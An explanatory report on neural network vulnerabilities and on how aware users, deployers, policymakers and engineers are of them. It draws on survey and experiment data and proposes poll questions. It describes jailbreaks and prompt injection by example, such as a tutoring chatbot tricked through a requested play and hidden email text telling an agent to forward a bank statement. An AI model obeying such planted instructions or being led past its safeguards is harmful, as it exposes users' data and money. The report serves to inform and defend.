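# Public awareness of neural network vulnerabilities and how researchers should communicate them

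## What are neural network vulnerabilities, and who needs to know about them?

A neural network is a computer program that learns its behaviour from examples. Its developers set up a large web of simple calculations, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers in that web until the outputs match the examples. Such networks recognise faces, sort spam and help steer cars. They also power chatbots and AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks such as answering email. Neural networks are usually accurate on ordinary inputs, but they can fail badly on inputs that someone has chosen to make them fail.

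A vulnerability is a property of a system that lets someone make it fail or break its rules. Researchers have known since 2013 that neural networks have unusual vulnerabilities. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the official taxonomy of the US standards agency NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) report more than 11,000 papers on the subject between 2021 and July 2024. It is less clear how much of this research has reached the people who use AI, buy it or make laws about it.

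### Four kinds of weakness

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a neural network gets it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took a picture that a network classified correctly, picked a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would produce that label. They found a barely visible change for every picture they tried, in every network they studied. One of those networks labeled a whole set of altered photographs as ostriches, including one of a yellow school bus, as *Malevolent Machine Learning* in Communications of the ACM recounts.

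Random noise doesn't have this effect. In a test on handwritten digits, a network still classified half of the images correctly under noise so heavy that a person could hardly read them. It classified none of the adversarial digits correctly, although the changes to them were more than ten times smaller. Adversarial inputs lie in small regions that random noise rarely reaches but a deliberate search finds easily. Physical objects can be adversarial too. In a 2017 experiment, a University of Michigan team put coloured stickers on a stop sign, and a network classified it as a 45 mph speed limit sign.

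Chatbots introduced the jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. For example, a chatbot that tutors pupils might be set up never to give away homework answers. A pupil could ask it for a short play in which a teacher reads out the answer to question four, and the chatbot might write the play. The pupil would have found a phrasing that the safeguards didn't cover, without breaking into the system. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of forbidden requests. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as biology or hacking.

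Prompt injection differs from a jailbreak in that the user is usually the victim, not the one breaking the rules. Someone hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them. In a harmless case, a hotel's web page could contain white text on a white background telling AI models to write summaries in rhyme, so that a traveller who asks for a summary gets verse. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes a more harmful version, in which the hidden text tells an agent to forward a file or send a payment. Ariel Fogel of the software security nonprofit OWASP called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" in June 2026 (Poireault, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, 2026), and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has warned that it may never go away entirely.

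Data poisoning happens earlier, during training. Someone adds or alters training examples so that the finished network misbehaves. Suppose a hobbyist trains a network to tell cats from dogs using photographs from the internet, and a prankster has slipped in pictures of dogs in red bow ties labelled "cat". The network may sort ordinary pets correctly and pass routine tests, but still call any dog in a red bow tie a cat. Researchers call a hidden trigger like this a backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues date the first poisoning attacks to 2006, before the 2013 discovery. Poisoning matters more now that developers train large models on text from the open internet, where anybody can post. In October 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported on joint work with the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute suggesting that poisoning "may be easier than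 previously believed".

### How they differ from software bugs

A programmer can fix an ordinary bug by rewriting the faulty line of code, and can often show that the fault is gone, but a neural network has no such line to rewrite. As Trusov, Limonova and Arlazarov explain in *A decade of adversarial examples* (2025), a network could in theory compute the right answer for every image, altered or not, but nobody knows how to write down the function that does this. Training approximates that function from data, and the approximation can be wrong for images that nobody has tested.

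Andrew Ilyas and colleagues at MIT explained part of why networks are vulnerable. They divided the patterns that a network learns into robust and non-robust ones. A dog's floppy ear is robust because it still indicates "dog" after small changes to the pixels. A faint texture may be just as real a clue to the label, but tiny changes can erase it or make it resemble the texture of another animal. People ignore such textures, but networks use them because they improve accuracy. On this account, some of the patterns that make a network accurate also make it vulnerable. This would explain why adversarial training, in which developers add adversarial examples to the training data, tends to reduce accuracy somewhat on ordinary pictures.

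Trusov and colleagues dislike the word "attack" because they see a fooled network as one that hasn't learned its task properly. The altered images don't fool people, so they argue that a network that classifies them correctly must be possible. They may well be right, but that doesn't help anyone who has to rely on existing networks.

Neural networks also lack the guarantees that modern cryptography often has. Tests measure how often a network is right on typical inputs, but an attacker looks for the worst input. Cryptographic proofs cover that case under stated conditions, while developers adopt most machine learning defences because they appear to work. According to Vassilev and colleagues, widely used machine learning methods have no comparable proofs, and theorists have begun to prove limits on what common defences can achieve.

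Certified defences are partial exceptions. Each comes with a proof that no change below a set size will alter the network's answer, but the sizes are tiny. FAR.AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) reports that one leading method, DensePure, certified correct answers on 77.8 percent of a standard set of images, and on only 54.6 percent when the permitted change tripled to a size that people still can't see. The best unprotected classifier of the time got 91 percent right on unaltered images.

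Better average performance doesn't guarantee good worst-case performance either. FAR.AI's researchers trained a program to exploit KataGo, which plays the board game Go at a superhuman level. Training the program took less than 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 97 percent of its games.

It also beat two other Go programs. This illustrates another difference, that a weakness in one network often carries over to others. Szegedy and colleagues saw this at the start, when they altered digits to fool one network and tested them on others of different design. Error rates ranged from 2 to 87 percent depending on the pair. In one pair of similar networks, a fifth of the altered digits fooled the second network, although it made no errors on digits with stronger random noise. An attacker can therefore prepare an attack on one model and use it against another whose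 internals they have never seen, though some attacks fail on the second model. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) addresses this danger.

Finally, fixing one attack rarely stops others like it. Companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026), but researchers keep finding others. In an experiment that Zorz reported in November 2026, researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH ran two automated attack tools against the same small model. One tool produced 7,132 working prompt injections and the other 4,282. To fix the model, the team retrained a copy on each collection, then tested both copies on attacks that neither had seen. At worst, the copy trained on the larger collection failed on 19 of 40 tasks and the other on 11,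 probably because the larger collection consisted largely of the same few tricks in new wording. The test was small, and the team had picked the tasks as known weak spots, but the pattern appeared in three of the four setups.

Most ordinary software would also fall to a determined attacker, as FAR.AI acknowledged in a 2023 essay. But the essay argued that software security had improved to the point where most attackers could not break into a major operating system, while exploiting machine learning was still "often alarmingly easy". The best-defended models are no longer that easy to exploit.

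### Defences by late 2026

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compared two models released six months apart and found that experts needed about 40 times as much effort to jailbreak the later one. The institute still found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. Xander Davies, who works there, reported in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) that the time needed had risen from ten minutes to seven hours. Davies also found that a model's general ability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in how well it resisted jailbreaks. Protection came from engineering work, so developers can't count on a more capable model being harder to jailbreak.

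Much of that work consists of layering defences, so that if an attack gets past one, another may stop it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, lists training the model to behave well, isolating it from other systems, blocking harmful exchanges and monitoring use.

In July 2026, FAR.AI measured how uneven the results are by running the same toolkit of known techniques against four leading models and estimating what an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. The estimate was 58 dollars for xAI's Grok 4.5 and, according to the technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), 278 dollars for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, so a universal jailbreak for either would cost more than an estimated 14,000 dollars. FAR.AI concluded that security "is a choice, not a limit of technology".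 That is fair for the attacks it ran, which all belong to classes with known defences, but too strong as a general statement. FAR.AI held some attacks back and assumed a low-effort attacker, and in February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute had introduced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

The results for prompt injection look similar. The team in Zorz's report built a training method that rewards variety in the practice attacks. After this training, off-the-shelf injections succeeded less than half a percent of the time on a standard set of agent tasks. Attackers who rewrote their injections around 250 times still got through on up to 10 percent of the known weak spots. So defences can make attacks much rarer and harder to carry out, but nobody can yet promise to prevent them all.

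### Flaws, hazards and incidents

People who report AI problems come from different professions and use different words. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, a proposal for a shared reporting form, set out four terms:

- A flaw is any set of conditions or behaviours that allows a breach of a system's safety or security policy, written or unwritten. It needs no attacker.
- A hazard is a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. Safety engineers use the word.
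- A vulnerability, in their table, has the same definition as a hazard and is the security professionals' term. In the narrower sense used above, it also involves someone who can exploit it.
- An incident is a real event that has already led to harm, loss or a breach of policy.

A chatbot that misstates medicine doses without an attacker's involvement has a flaw that is a hazard. If a patient takes the wrong dose, that is an incident. An email assistant that obeys hidden instructions has a vulnerability from the day it goes into service, even if no one ever exploits it. Awareness matters most before anyone does, when harm can still be prevented.

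### Who has to decide, and what they need to know

Four groups make decisions that depend on this knowledge. Users decide what to entrust to a system, such as access to their inbox, and whether to check what it did. Deployers, the organisations that put an AI system to use, choose a model and decide what it may access and who will monitor it for failures. They can now get some help choosing a model from a safety index that the testing company Artificial Analysis launched on 1 December 2026. The index, described in *Toward a safer future* (2026), includes a test of whether models' refusals hold up under common adversarial techniques.

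Policymakers decide what to require of developers and deployers. They may also have to respond when somebody reports a weakness in a model already in use, as a government did in June 2026 after a report of a jailbreak in Claude Fable 5. AI researchers find most of the weaknesses. They decide how much to publish, when to publish it, and whether to tell the developer privately first, which is called coordinated disclosure.

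Within each group, some people understand vulnerabilities more deeply than others. Suppose a clinic manager is considering buying an assistant that reads patients' email. A manager who has only heard that hidden text can trick such assistants may think the problem is solved once the vendor says it has patched the case in the news. A manager with a better grasp knows that the case belongs to a class of attacks with no general fix, and that a differently worded attack may still work. Acting on this knowledge is a further step, such as letting the assistant draft replies but having a person send them.

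These three levels (having heard, understanding, acting) don't always come in order. An employee can follow a sensible company rule without knowing the reason for it, and a manager who understands the risk may buy the product anyway because the budget year is ending. People can also draw too broad a conclusion from what they learn. Someone who takes "no general fix" to mean that all models are equally unsafe has missed the gap between $58 and $14,000, and may see no reason to pay for the safer model.

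The main questions about public awareness are how many users, deployers and policymakers have reached each level, and whether those who stop at the first level make worse decisions as a result. The question for researchers is how to report and explain a weakness so that more people understand it correctly and act on it, without showing attackers how to exploit it.

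## How much do the public and policymakers know?

In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults, 96 percent said they had heard or read at least a little about AI. Almost half had heard a lot, up from 26 percent in 2022. The share who had heard of chatbots rose from 72 percent in August 2024 to 87 percent. Eighteen percent said they were extremely or very confident in their ability to use chatbots, 22 percent were somewhat confident, and 8 percent were not too or not at all confident. Another 51 percent don't use them.

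Neither question tests whether people know about chatbots' weaknesses. A security researcher who breaks chatbots for a living and a student who uses one to tidy up essays could both answer "a lot" and "very confident". The confidence question is about getting a chatbot to do what you want, and you can be good at that without knowing what a stranger could make it do. The 96 percent is at best a rough upper limit on the share of Americans who have heard of jailbreaks or prompt injection, and the actual share could be far lower.

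### Worry and knowledge

Many polls ask how people feel about AI. In Pew's full report, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found that about seven in ten Americans expect AI to make their personal information less secure, while 3 percent expect the opposite. People who expect less security could be picturing very different things, such as a company selling chat records, a criminal using AI to write scam emails, or an assistant obeying instructions hidden in a message. Only the last of these involves a vulnerability in a neural network.

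According to Bitkom's *Deutsche wünschen sich mehr KI-Sicherheit* (2026), a November press release from Germany's digital industry association, 92 percent of Germans want an emergency off switch for all AI systems, and nearly half fear that AI could wipe out humanity. Someone could hold both views and still connect an AI agent to their inbox without considering the risks.

In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) drew on a database of about 1,800 survey questions from 218 studies between 2014 and 2023. Their main findings concern awareness and use of AI, general sentiment, jobs, regulation, differences between groups and countries, and attitudes to particular applications. They caution that what people think about something differs from how they feel about it, and that neither translates directly into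 what they do. People who understood more about AI were often more optimistic about it, but could also be more concerned about certain risks. A poll of worries therefore can't replace a test of knowledge, because a well-informed person may be more or less worried than average.

The review also found too few good surveys that repeat the same questions over time, and too little use of validated measures, which are questions that researchers have checked to confirm they measure what they are supposed to. More of both would help show whether public knowledge of AI's weaknesses is growing.

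### A German survey that asked directly

In a 2026 survey, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) and the police crime prevention office asked more than 3,000 internet users about attacks on AI. Heise online's *AI fraud* reports that only 38 percent considered it realistic that someone could manipulate an AI agent into disclosing personal data, though researchers have repeatedly shown that this is possible. Only a minority of respondents knew of prompt injection through documents.

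The 38 percent figure could be too high or too low. Some people may have said yes out of a general suspicion of computers, and some may have said no because they didn't know what an AI agent was. Still, a majority did not see the danger even when the pollsters described it, which is an easier test than thinking of it unprompted.

People's ratings of their own skill may be unreliable. In the same survey, 47 percent of respondents believed that they could recognise AI-generated images and videos, but only 28 percent had ever looked for visual errors such as wrong shadows, 19 percent had checked whether the source was reliable, and a third had never used any of the common checks.

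For comparison with older threats, Bitkom's *Von Malware bis Passkey* (2026) reports a spring telephone survey of 1,005 people in Germany about their familiarity with various security terms. Phishing, in which criminals use fake emails or websites to get passwords or payment details, has been around since the 1990s, and banks constantly warn their customers about it. Even so, only 43 percent said they knew what it was, and another 34 percent had only heard of it. For malware, the figures were 35 and 33 percent. Prompt injection is a much newer term, so far fewer people probably know it. Felix Kuhlenkamp, Bitkom's head of security, said that knowing the terms doesn't automatically lead to safe behaviour.

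### What users do with chatbots

The most detailed evidence on ordinary users comes from Britain. For *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), Grosse and Ebert screened 3,270 UK adults in June and July 2024. The sample closely matched the population in age, gender and ethnicity. Of these adults, 1,166 (35.7 percent) used a chatbot at least once a week, and 1,043 of those weekly users completed the main questionnaire. After removing people who failed an attention check, rushed, or turned out not to use chatbots, the researchers had 906 regular users. Of these, 601 used chatbots at work and 763 in their leisure time, and many did both.

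Grosse and Ebert asked about behaviour that attacks described in research depend on. Prompt injection, for example, works only if a model reads material an attacker has written or altered, and it can do more damage if the model also has access to other programs, such as email.

| Behaviour | At work (601 users) | In leisure time (763 users) |
|---|---|---|
| Shared text, documents or images they hadn't created themselves | 39.3% | 34.9% |
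| Gave the chatbot access to other programs | 23.6% | 15.6% |
| Did both | 12.0% | 8.3% |
| Never edited out sensitive information | 18.8% | 25.8% |

The third row matters most, because hidden text in somebody else's file could then reach the user's calendar or inbox. About one in eight of the people who used chatbots at work had done both things. Most of the files were presumably harmless, and Grosse and Ebert point to other research suggesting that real attacks of this kind are rare. But their figures show that the user behaviour such attacks rely on is not unusual.

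They also looked for traits that might predict who takes these risks. At work, the only significant predictor of connecting a chatbot to other programs was whether the person's workplace allowed chatbots. Neither people's ratings of their own technical skill nor their concern about security predicted it. If that holds up elsewhere, an employer's rules may matter more than employees' beliefs about the technology.

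People might have jailbroken a chatbot without knowing the term, so the researchers asked whether a chatbot had ever refused them a task and then whether they had tried to get the answer anyway. Of the 351 people who had met a refusal, 231 (roughly two in three) had tried, about half of them more than once. Those 231 were 28 percent of the 834 people who answered this part of the survey, or about 25 percent of all 906 participants. Their reasons were divided about evenly between entertainment, testing the chatbot's limits and wanting a particular piece of information. One was writing a book and couldn't get the chatbot to describe a gory scene.

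Trying to get round a refusal is therefore fairly ordinary behaviour, and Grosse and Ebert wonder whether "exploring a new technology" would often be a better name for it. But it is weaker evidence that people understand the vulnerability involved. The survey counted attempts whether or not they worked, and someone who rewords a request and gets an answer has learned only that rewording worked on this chatbot this time. They may never consider that a stranger could do the same to their bank's customer service bot.

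Two questions did test knowledge. When asked whether chatbot companies could use their data to improve a model, 53.8 percent didn't know, 10.5 percent thought their data wasn't used this way, and only 35.8 percent knew that it could be. Even fewer, 14.1 percent, knew whether they could opt out. These questions concern company policy rather than vulnerabilities, but the two are connected because a model can memorise parts of its training data, which an attacker may later be able to extract.

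Earlier studies suggest that unread privacy policies explain only part of the gap in users' knowledge. *Beyond PII* (2025) describes one team's finding that some users thought chatbots worked like search engines and didn't understand risks such as memorisation. Another team found that many users had mistaken ideas about what opting out of training or deleting their data would achieve. Most studies of this kind are small or cover a single country. Confusing a chatbot with a search engine is understandable, but it can leave people unaware of another risk. A search engine only finds and displays the text on a web page, so someone who thinks a chatbot works the same way has no reason to expect it to obey instructions in that text.

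Grosse and Ebert's survey relies on self-reports. Some respondents may not have admitted to pasting in a password, and others may not have realised that they had shared anything sensitive, for instance when asking for advice about their depression. The fieldwork is also more than two years old, and far more people now use AI agents that can act on their behalf. The most important limitation is that the survey measured behaviour more than knowledge. A person who uploads a supplier's PDF may never have heard of prompt injection, or may know about it and have decided to trust this supplier.

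### Whether people recognise an attack

Some researchers have shown people an attack and checked whether they recognised it. Zhang, Chen and Xiong surveyed 100 US car owners online about self-driving cars for *Human Drivers’ Situation Awareness of Autonomous Driving Under Physical-world Attacks*. Participants looked at pictures of a normal stop sign and an altered one, and of a clean road and one with a dirty-looking patch designed to confuse a car's lane detection. The researchers didn't mention any tampering. Participants could see that the altered sign and road looked different and thought the AI was less likely to cope with them, but on average they still leaned towards thinking it would.

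Each participant then watched a short simulated drive. In one video, the car reached the patch, swerved and hit an oncoming truck. Of the 43 people who saw it, 28 blamed an error or confusion in the AI, and several thought the patch was ice. In the other video, the car overshot the altered stop sign. Only three of the 57 viewers mentioned anything malicious about the sign, and 25 gave answers suggesting they saw no need for a driver to take over. When Zhang and colleagues asked directly, participants in both groups tended to disagree that an intentional attack had caused the situation.

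The people who blamed the AI for the crash were partly right, because the system did misread the road. But they missed that someone might have caused the misreading on purpose, and could therefore do it again on another road. The stop-sign result is weaker, because the researchers acknowledge that the sign's size and angle in the video may have made the changes hard to see.

Technical training doesn't necessarily help. In *Image Scaling Attack Simulation*, Kelly, Flanery and Chamon (2024) tested 78 people from computing departments, mostly students. An image scaling attack hides one picture inside another, so that a photo looks like a dog at full size but turns into a cat when software shrinks it for a neural network. The researchers told participants that a network was doing badly at telling cats from dogs, showed them some of its training pictures, and asked them to work out why. Most suspected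 a problem with the pictures, but only two said that someone had tampered with them, even though the researchers had chosen examples with unusually visible traces of the attack.

The researchers then explained the attack and asked whether people had considered one. Of the 78 people, 49 percent said they had, compared with only two people before the explanation. Some may have thought of an attack earlier and dismissed it, but the size of the gap is a reason to be cautious about asking people what they knew after telling them the answer. The explanation also didn't make people reliable at detecting altered pictures. In a quiz with three altered pictures and four clean ones, an average of 57 percent spotted each altered picture, while 37 percent wrongly flagged each clean one.

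In *Are You Sure?*, the largest of these experiments, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people complete realistic tasks with AI agents that the researchers had secretly compromised. In one task, participants chose the best job candidate while a hidden note in a résumé skewed the agent's ranking. Beforehand, about 75 percent felt confident that they could spot problems with AI. Afterwards, the researchers asked whether they had noticed anything "unusual or questionable" in the agent's output. Among those who had seen only a general disclaimer at the start, 8.6 percent answered yes or unsure. 2.7 percent correctly described the attack.

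This group should have done well, since nearly nine in ten had a degree and 39 percent worked in IT or other technical jobs. Li and colleagues argue that experts can be more vulnerable than other users, because in the disclaimer group 6.8 percent of those with advanced technical expertise noticed something, against 9.6 percent of the rest. Going by the group sizes in their results table, that is about five people against eleven, too few to show whether experts are more vulnerable. The paper also gives two sizes for the disclaimer group, 101 and 183, so its percentages are best treated as approximate, but even a large error would still mean that most people noticed nothing.

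Participants who failed to notice the attack may still have known that such attacks exist. They had a job to finish, and one explained that they had been "more focused on solving problems". A security professional in a hurry might also have missed the hidden note. The result is stronger evidence of overconfidence than of ignorance, because people who expect to catch a compromised agent by reading its output are mostly mistaken.

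### What legislators and officials know

Surveys of the public reveal very little about what policymakers know. Gottfried and colleagues found that 67 percent of Americans have little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62 percent in 2024. This is a measure of opinion about officials, and much of that opinion seems to be partisan. Between 2024 and 2026, the share lacking confidence fell from 70 to 61 percent among Republicans and rose by 20 points to 74 percent among Democrats. The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican during that period, which explains the pattern better than any change in what officials know about AI.

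Parts of government understand the subject very well. The US standards agency NIST publishes the taxonomy of attacks, the UK AI Security Institute finds jailbreaks itself, and the BSI knew enough about hidden instructions to ask the German public about them. But these specialists usually don't vote on bills or order companies to withdraw models. We can't tell from the surveys described above how much of their knowledge reaches ministers, legislators and their staff, because none sampled officials as a group.

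Policymakers also need to know somewhat different things from users. Suppose a minister learns that someone has jailbroken a widely used model. The minister should ask how wide a range of forbidden requests the jailbreak covers, how much skill and money it took, and whether it also works on rival models. A minister who has never heard of jailbreaks may conclude that only this model is defective, while one who has heard only that nobody can fully prevent them may dismiss a report that deserves urgent attention. Either mistake could be serious, and asking ministers how familiar they are with AI in general wouldn't show which one they were likely to make.

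### Three questions that would measure the gap

The evidence is thin. It consists of one German survey with a direct question, a British survey that mostly measured behaviour, and a few experiments on people who were younger or more educated than the general public. Pollsters could improve on it cheaply by adding three questions to an existing survey:

1. "How familiar are you with each of these terms: phishing, AI jailbreak, prompt injection, adversarial example, token rinsing?" For each term, the choices are "I could explain it", "I have heard of it but couldn't explain it" and "I have never heard of it".

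2. "An AI assistant can read and send your email. You ask it to summarise a message from a stranger. The message contains text that you can't see, telling the assistant to forward your bank statement. What would happen?"
   - The assistant would ignore the text, because it only takes instructions from you.
   - The assistant might forward the statement.
   - The assistant would certainly forward the statement, because no AI system can resist hidden instructions.
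   - I don't know.

3. "A company says that it has fixed a trick that made its chatbot break its own rules. Which of these is most likely?"
   - Nobody can make the chatbot break its rules any more.
   - That trick no longer works, but other tricks may.
   - The fix makes no difference, because all chatbots are equally easy to trick.
   - I don't know.

The first question uses Bitkom's format but adds an invented term, "token rinsing." Anyone who offers to explain it is overstating their knowledge, so the number who do gives a rough idea of how far to discount the other answers. The question also includes phishing, a threat that people have had decades to learn about, for comparison.

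In the other two questions, the second answer is correct, one wrong answer is too trusting, and the other is too alarmed. This keeps general anxiety about AI from being counted as knowledge, which could easily happen if the only choices were "safe" and "unsafe". Pollsters should shuffle the answers. They should also ask all three questions before explaining anything, because many of Kelly and colleagues' participants remembered suspecting an attack once they had heard about it.

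Legislators, officials and their staff could answer the same questions anonymously. A random sample of 1,000 members of the public would have a margin of error of about three percentage points, and a sample of 100 legislators about ten. The larger margin would still show whether most members of a parliament know that other jailbreaks may follow one that has been fixed, or hardly any do. The questionnaire could also include Grosse and Ebert's questions about uploads and connected programs. Pollsters could then check whether people who choose the right answers are also more careful about what they let a chatbot read and do.

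## How much do the people who build and deploy AI know?

Most of the research on this question is about the engineers and data scientists who build machine learning systems, which includes collecting data, training or adapting models and fitting them into products. The main studies came out between 2020 and 2024, but their data collection had ended by mid-2023, before many companies had let AI agents act for them. There is less evidence on deployers who buy AI ready-made, and most of it comes from two British government surveys.

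The older studies asked about adversarial examples, data poisoning and attacks that extract information from a model. In model stealing, someone sends a model many inputs, records its answers and uses them to build a copy. In membership inference, someone works out from a model's answers whether a particular record, such as a patient's file, was in the training data. The lists of attacks in these studies didn't include jailbreaks or prompt injection.

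### What practitioners knew in the early 2020s

Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, interviewed 28 organisations for Microsoft, speaking at each to the developer in charge of machine learning and the person in charge of security. These organisations had good reason to be well informed, since 18 had more than 1,000 employees and 22 worked in sensitive fields such as banking, health care and government. Only five said they had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning. Nearly nine in ten lacked the right tools to secure their models. The paper's introduction gives the figure as 25 of 28, while its results section gives 22 of 25, leaving out three government bodies that didn't answer the question properly.

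All 28 said that the security of their AI mattered to the business, but only six were ready to assign staff to it. One security analyst, who was busy with phishing and malware, said that attacks on models looked "futuristic". Many analysts assumed that the popular toolkits for building neural networks, from companies such as Google and Facebook, already protected against these attacks. But a toolkit can be free of bugs and still produce a vulnerable network, so analysts can't rely on a big company's testing as they sensibly would with ordinary software.

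Boenisch, Battis and colleagues (2021), in *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems*, surveyed people online between July and October 2020. After they excluded students, 83 practitioners remained, most of them in Europe. The questionnaire listed four kinds of attack and briefly explained each one, so that respondents could recognize attacks they knew by other names. Even so, 24 percent had heard of none of them. The true figure for the profession may well have been higher, because the survey was unpaid and presented as a study of security and privacy awareness, and only 94 of the 1,471 people who clicked on the link finished it.

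Boenisch and colleagues combined the answers about attacks and defences into an awareness score. People who had worked with machine learning for longer tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.36, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), but people with higher degrees did not. Only 30 percent had learned about the subject at university, and most had learned it on the job or taught themselves. Nearly two thirds rated the security of their models as important or very important, but they knew no more about it than the others. A company may therefore sincerely say it takes AI security seriously while knowing very little about it.

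Surveys like these measure how many people recognise an attack, but not how they think it works. In *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2022) interviewed 15 people at European start-ups and other small companies, and asked them to draw their systems and mark where an attacker might interfere. Although a separate test confirmed that they knew machine learning well, many of them confused attacks on models with ordinary computer security threats. One participant thought that an attacker would have to break into Google's cloud infrastructure to poison the training data, although the company's model learned from data that users uploaded. Another, asked about backdoors, thought of malicious code in a software package, which is what the word means to most programmers.

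This confusion can lead people to protect the wrong thing. Suppose a birdwatching app learns from photos that its users label. Strong passwords and encryption will keep intruders off the company's servers, but anyone with an ordinary account can still poison the training data by labelling pigeons as falcons. An engineer who thinks of poisoning as a kind of break-in may wrongly conclude that the app is safe because its servers are secure.

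In the interviews, three participants underestimated their protection. They had people checking data or results to maintain quality, and didn't realise that this also made attacks harder.

Seven of the 15 doubted that anyone would have the motive or ability to attack their models, and four said someone else, such as a client or another team, was responsible for handling the problem. One who worked in medicine couldn't see what anybody would gain by fooling the company's model.

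### How often practitioners had seen an attack

The doubters had some evidence on their side. For *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 practitioners, and 24 of them (17.3 percent) said that someone had circumvented an AI system of theirs. But when the researchers read the descriptions, only five were about attacks on a model:

- Job seekers had spammed a recruitment system to improve their chances.
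- Two people described self-driving cars that misread images, but doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose.
- One person wrote vaguely of systems retrained to give false outputs.
- A partner company's employees, whose job was to label training data, feared that automation would replace them. They stalled or sabotaged the labelling.

Of the other 19 descriptions, six were of data breaches, four were of ordinary security problems such as criminals using a company's computers to mine cryptocurrency, and nine were too vague to classify. Even if all nine vague answers referred to attacks on models, the total would be 14 people, or one in ten. Some attacks may have gone unnoticed. In the experiments with secretly compromised AI agents, hardly anyone noticed the compromise while they were working.

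Half of the participants thought an attack on their AI in the next 12 months was unlikely or very unlikely, which was a fair estimate given these numbers. A low likelihood is less reassuring for a system whose failure could kill someone, or for one that becomes a more attractive target as its use spreads.

The questionnaire also included an invented attack, in which a pattern in the training data would delete the finished model. Some participants said they were very concerned about it, but overall the group rated it clearly below the real attacks, so their concern about the real ones rested on at least some understanding. People who said they knew about attacks on machine learning were more concerned about individual attacks than those who didn't.

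Participants who had experienced a circumvention, or thought one was likely, tended to work at companies with more protective measures, such as incident response plans. It isn't clear whether the concern or the measures came first. Worried engineers may persuade a company to act, but meetings held after an attack may also make engineers worry.

### What stopped people from learning and acting

Kumar and colleagues had shown that organisations lacked knowledge and tools, but not why. Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I’m a stats guy*, looked for the reasons in 90-minute interviews with 21 data engineers, data scientists and machine learning engineers. They found obstacles to learning about attacks, assessing them and defending against them.

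Practitioners mostly learned what their current project required. The people who set those requirements, some of whom were not technical, asked for systems that worked, and attacks rarely came up. Some participants also thought security belonged to another profession, and one called computer science and cybersecurity "completely separate fields".

When participants did consider attacks, they often misjudged how one would happen. One believed that adversarial examples required someone to get deep into the company's internal systems and change its data, although an attacker may only need to submit an altered input like any other user. Nearly all participants measured their models' accuracy without testing the models against attackers. The tests that did exist were improvised. One participant would invite colleagues to type in anything they liked and promise a treat to whoever broke the model.

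Defending a model was harder still, because one team might collect the data, another train the model and a third put it into service. Cleaning poisoned data is the first team's job and robust training is the second's, so defence could easily end up as nobody's responsibility. Security staff were often further removed from this work. One participant said that they and the security team lived in "two different sets of worlds". Defences also cost money and sometimes reduced accuracy, and a participant who worked with a bank said the bank put accuracy first because errors lost it money.

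With 21 interviews, Mink and colleagues could identify obstacles but not measure how common they were. Several of these obstacles would remain even if every engineer took a good course on adversarial machine learning. An engineer who understands poisoning still can't clean data that another team collects, or decide how much accuracy a bank should give up for security.

### What researchers got wrong about practice

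Academic researchers also had gaps in their knowledge. They usually attacked a single model in isolation, while 11 of the 15 people Bieringer and colleagues interviewed described a sequence of steps, sometimes with several models. A company that reads invoices might clean up each scan, pass it to one model that finds the total and another that identifies the supplier, and then have an accountant check large payments. If an altered scan fools the first model in a laboratory, the company's cleaning step may remove the alteration, or the accountant may catch the error. But each extra step can also go wrong.

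*Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) summarises several studies which found that most research on attacks concerned adversarial examples, while practitioners worried most about poisoning and model theft. When Kumar and colleagues asked organisations which attack would hurt them most, ten chose poisoning, six chose model stealing and two chose adversarial examples. None chose adversarial examples in the physical world, such as stickers on a stop sign, probably because none of these organisations made cars or drones.

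Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) made the most thorough comparison of research with practice, in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*. They used earlier literature reviews to establish what an attacker must be able to do in each of the six most studied attacks, such as alter training data or send the model inputs and see its outputs. Between April and July 2023, they then asked 271 practitioners whether an outsider could do these things to a system the practitioners worked on.

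Each of the six attacks was possible against at least some of the systems. In 32.8 percent of cases, outsiders could submit inputs and see the outputs but had no access to the training data or the model's internals. In 25.1 percent, outsiders had no access at all. Another quarter of participants left at least one of the relevant questions blank.

Much of the research, however, assumed that attackers had more access than outsiders usually did. Many methods for making adversarial examples require the attacker to see the model's internal numbers and choose its inputs, which outsiders could do in only 4.1 percent of cases. Attacks that require only submitting inputs were possible in 34.6 percent of cases.

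Researchers also misjudged how many inputs, or queries, an attacker could send. The table compares the number of queries that published attacks needed with the number that practitioners said an outsider could make.

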